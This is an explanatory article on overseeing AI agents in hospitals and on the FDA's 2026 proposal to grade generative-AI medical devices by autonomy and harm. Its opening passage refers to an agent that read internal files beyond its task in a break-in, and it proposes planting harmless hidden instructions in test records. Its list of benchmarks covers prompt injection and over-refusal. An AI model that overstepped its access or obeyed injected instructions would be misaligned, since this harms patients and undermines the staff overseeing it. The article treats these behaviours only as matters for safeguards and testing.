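Human approval is most practical when it covers only steps that staff can't reverse. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps a day, 20 of them irreversible, and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving only the irreversible steps would take 10 minutes a day, whereas approving all 500 would take more than four hours, and the reviewer would soon be approving steps without reading them. Amazon adopted a version of this idea after the December interruption, when it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It has not published figures on how many mistakes the reviews stop.

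Someone has to list the irreversible steps in advance, though, and the list can easily miss dangerous ones. The Medicare agent was looking for information, and a rule that covered only deletions and payments would have let it read the internal files without asking anyone. A hospital's list should include sending patient data outside the hospital and opening records unrelated to the task.

Logs alone don't stop a break-in. OpenAI had kept enough data to reconstruct this one but didn't look at it until another incident prompted a search. Logs are still essential for finding out which patients an error affected, provided they record the agent under its own name and the agent can't alter them. A hospital could also use them to test its monitoring by planting harmless hidden instructions in dummy records and counting how many the agent follows and how many the security team notices. However, a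 real attacker may try things the testers hadn't thought of.

Every agent should also have a named owner, a person who knows what it is allowed to do, receives warnings about it and can switch it off. Without one, a warning can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. It arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday and waited for a daily mailbox check on Friday afternoon, although the agency had a security team working around the clock. At a hospital, the owner needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a plan for the agent's unfinished work, because patients will still need appointments and prescriptions once the agent is off.

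## The FDA's proposal to grade medical AI by autonomy and harm

Hospitals are starting to use AI agents before the FDA has decided how to judge them. On August 18, 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The agency suggests grading each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Functions with a higher grade would need more evidence. No rule has changed. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it suggests.

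The FDA usually relies on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the agency's concern that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Such testing was practical for IDx-DR because it can report only a few results, but patients can ask a chatbot anything, and it may give different answers to the same question.

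### How the grid works

The FDA's proposed grid grades a device by its autonomy and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Autonomy has four levels. At the first, the device gives information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease or stroke, without directing anyone to act. At the second, its information directs action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care. At the third, the device acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth it acts fully autonomously.

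*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, goes through the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information. Among fully autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting a stroke patient on clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding.

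Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, which device makers already assess under an international standard. As a device becomes more independent, people oversee it less and more of its errors reach the patient. Adding severity to the supervision formula combines the two:

**harm = errors × share that take effect × harm per error**

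The table applies it to the FDA's examples. All the numbers are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

| Example | What the device does | Share of errors that take effect | Harm per error | Harm from 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk score | Informs | 10% | 20 | 200 |
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Directs action | 80% | 1 | 80 |
| Whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Directs action | 80% | 500 | 40,000 |
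| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | 100% | 5 | 500 |
| Clot-dissolving treatment for stroke | Acts alone | 100% | 500 | 50,000 |

Here the chest pain advice causes 80 times as much harm as the autonomous prescriptions, although patients can ignore it. Most follow it, so removing their choice would increase the harm by only a quarter. Autonomy increases harm more when it replaces checks by a capable person. If a doctor used to stop 80% of a device's errors, letting it act alone would multiply the harm by five.

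The FDA is also considering whether devices for patients are riskier than devices for professionals, because patients are less able to judge a device's answers. Innolitics describes this as a move up the consequences axis. It would fit better on the autonomy axis, because a patient who can't spot a mistake is more likely to act on it, but the mistake itself is no worse.

Placing a device on the first axis can also be difficult. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepts that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. It would therefore assess realistic conversations as a whole. A reminder to "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive. A device that sends everyone to hospital would also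 score worse, because needless emergency visits do harm.

A company can reduce the risk by limiting what the generative part of a device decides. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, whose product the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but the product's decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department nevertheless told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The department probably doesn't count devices whose decisions follow a fixed protocol.

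The grid covers one wrong output at a time, so it leaves out common-cause failures. Many companies build their devices on a model from another developer. If that developer updates the model, every device that uses it could start making the same mistake on the same day. The FDA asks how companies should detect such updates, but the number of patients a single fault could reach doesn't affect a device's grade.

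### An exam for the device

The FDA's proposed testing is based on how doctors qualify. Medical students pass exams, practise under supervision and face further checks later, without being tested on every case they might meet. Similarly, a device would be tested on a set of benchmarks, then shown to work in clinical conditions. The tests would cover the finished product, with all its instructions and safeguards, because the underlying model can behave differently without them.

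The benchmarks have ten elements, and a company would use those that suit its device. Three test safety, meaning whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope and admits uncertainty. Staying within scope includes resisting prompt injection, but a device that refuses too many reasonable requests also fails. Four elements cover clinical skills, such as calculating a dose from a patient's weight. Two test whether the device still performs well when someone rewords a question and when patients differ in accent, literacy or other ways.

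The tenth element applies to agents. Testers would check whether an agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool has returned an error, and stops for human approval before taking an irreversible step. They would assess the agent's actions as well as its answer, which the Medicare break-in showed is necessary. However, a benchmark can include only the tools and obstacles its designers thought of.

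Another weakness of public benchmarks, which the FDA acknowledges, is that a model may have seen the questions during training. A high score would then partly reflect memorization.

The comparison with doctors is also limited. An exam is informative about people because someone who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones. AI systems are often more uneven, so a device could pass a difficult section on drug interactions and still misread a simple unit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform that don't imply the device has general, human-like ability. This is a good argument for choosing the benchmarks carefully, though most of the ten elements are already fairly specific.

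### Five ways to confirm the result

The FDA lists five forms that clinical confirmation could take, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column gives a weakness of each.

| Method | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes information from past patients | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its outputs don't affect treatment | How staff would respond to its mistakes |
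| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | How people who are ill or frightened describe their symptoms |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases | Errors that the clinicians also overlook |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial | Errors too rare to appear among the patients studied |

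A device wouldn't have to go through all five methods, and the FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. That seems reasonable for a low-risk device. For a supervised device, however, the first two methods measure how often the device is wrong but not how often the clinician catches its mistakes, so at least one test should have clinicians use the device while it makes some known mistakes.

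The FDA distinguishes a device working with a clinician from one working alone. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency might judge the device and clinician as a team if that is how the device will be used. The standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice".

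These standards can lead to very different decisions. A device that matches the median clinician is worse than about half of them, so patients with a good doctor could get worse care by switching to it. But it could be a great improvement for someone who can't get an appointment. It would also repeat the same mistakes more consistently than a thousand median clinicians, who don't all misread a symptom in the same way.

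### Less proof before release

The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or software change. The agency also asks whether AI could do some of the monitoring.

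Innolitics strongly supports this trade, which its author proposed to the FDA's advisers in 2024. He argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it. Monitoring can catch problems that no one predicted, and the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before its product reaches patients. He has a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but he is right that no early test can cover an update the developer makes a year later.

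This argument shows why a company should monitor its device after release. It doesn't show that the company should test less beforehand, because errors that monitoring finds have already reached patients. Suppose clinicians review a random 5% of a device's outputs and recognise every serious error they see. By the rule of three, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one serious error once the device has made enough of them for about three to be expected in the sample:

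**serious errors made by then ≈ 3 ÷ share of outputs reviewed**

With 5% reviewed, that is 60 errors. The next table assumes that patients use the device 10,000 times a month.

| True rate of serious errors | Serious errors per month | Time until a 95% chance of finding one | Serious errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18 days | 60 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 months | 60 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 years | 60 |

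Monitoring detects a bad device quickly and a fairly good one slowly, but the same number of serious errors occurs before detection in both cases. Reviewing 10% of outputs would halve that number from 60 to 30. Patient complaints could reveal a problem sooner, while reviewers who miss errors would delay its detection.

Getting a useful product a year earlier might justify sixty wrong recommendations for a skin cream, but it would not justify sixty wrong decisions about clot-dissolving drugs. The trade therefore makes most sense for devices low on the consequences axis, and the FDA should be very reluctant to offer it for devices near the top, even those that only give advice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't said how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid.

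Shadow deployment offers some of the same benefits at less risk. Reviewers test the device on real patients in a clinic and can count its errors before any of them affects treatment. But this still takes time and money, and patients who would have benefited from the device have to wait.

The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

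The trade would also depend on enforcement. Lenz says that an earlier FDA guidance document allowed data collected after release to fill gaps in the evidence for a device's effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the ideas for control after release may require new legal powers. Without them, a company would still launch earlier, but patients would have to rely on monitoring that the FDA might be unable to compel.

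### Industry, hospitals and patients

The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The comments gave the FDA widely differing advice.

The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but says the descriptions are too vague for companies and reviewers to place devices consistently. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different medical fields. It also fears that requirements will increase sharply at the boundaries between categories, so that companies design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. For example, a company might change "go to hospital now" to "people with these symptoms often go to hospital", which would affect patients in much the same way. Requirements that rise gradually would reduce this incentive, though at some point the FDA still has to decide whether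 a device needs a prospective study.

The Chamber also opposes treating a device as riskier just because patients use it. It compares a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. The first is clearly safer, because a doctor will see the information before anything happens. No doctor reviews the second tool's recommendation before the patient can act on it, so the FDA's concern about patients seems justified for devices like that.

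Device companies have been less enthusiastic about the monitoring half of the exchange. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, the trade group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and preferred to rely on existing quality rules and a risk-based approach, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association, in its response, wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices and asked the FDA to address shortages of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7.

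Both groups have a point, since checking a poison ivy chatbot as thoroughly as a stroke program would waste effort. But if the FDA relaxed its early requirements and the industry then succeeded in limiting monitoring, patients would lose both protections. The agency could avoid this by making each authorisation conditional on a specific monitoring plan.

Clinicians and the industry disagreed about how the FDA should regulate generative AI even before the paper came out. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed argued that the agency already had sufficient tools, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its procedures.

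Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was glad to see the emphasis on monitoring because current standards are too loose. This does not mean she endorses less testing. She thinks sellers are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience they don't always do so.

The grid would apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices, and Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which generative products those are. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when their makers don't market them for health. The lack of such oversight is a serious gap in the proposal, because someone with chest pain may well ask a general chatbot, and its bad advice could do as much harm as a medical device's.

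### Two existing approaches to human oversight

American law already treats some software differently when a professional can check its advice. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains when clinical decision support software is not legally a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter, the tests include whether the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

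Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the kidney test and the published guideline behind its recommendation. A doctor can check both, so the program may not count as a device. If it gives only the dose, the doctor has to trust the recommendation, and the FDA is more likely to regulate the program.

This distinction is sensible, but it is based on whether a doctor can check the advice, and patients' safety depends on whether the doctor actually does. The experiments on automation bias show how large the gap between the two can be. The new grid partly makes up for this by including the consequences of an error. A tired doctor who accepts a wrong dose of a skin cream does much less damage than one who accepts a wrong dose of a blood thinner, even if both could have checked. Arnold & Porter stress that the paper leaves the January guidance unchanged and that the two schemes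 don't match exactly.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

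That last requirement is unusually realistic, but the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors a supervisor must catch, so a company could provide a clear display, a warning and an override button without knowing whether anyone uses them in time.

The right to stop a system helps only when stopping is safe. Article 14 addresses this by requiring the system to halt in a safe state. For an insulin pump, returning to a fixed rate is much closer to a safe state than switching off.

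Article 14 covers AI in medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this would apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028.

### From discussion to guidance

On October 1, 2026, the FDA put draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The director of its digital health centre has said the goal is formal policy, with both general guidance and narrower documents on difficult topics (Mondaq, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

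Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), written by lawyers, says the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. In late October Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a draft bill that would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and let it review software changes on a rolling basis. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the committee was taking comments until December 1.

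Rolling reviews would suit software that changes often, but they wouldn't by themselves require a company to look for errors after release. A bill that also gave the FDA clear authority to require monitoring would make the agency's proposed trade much safer.

This process could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency developed policy through individual decisions. It accepted the first plans for pre-approved software changes in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The first generative devices it authorises could similarly set the standard for evidence before any guidance is final.
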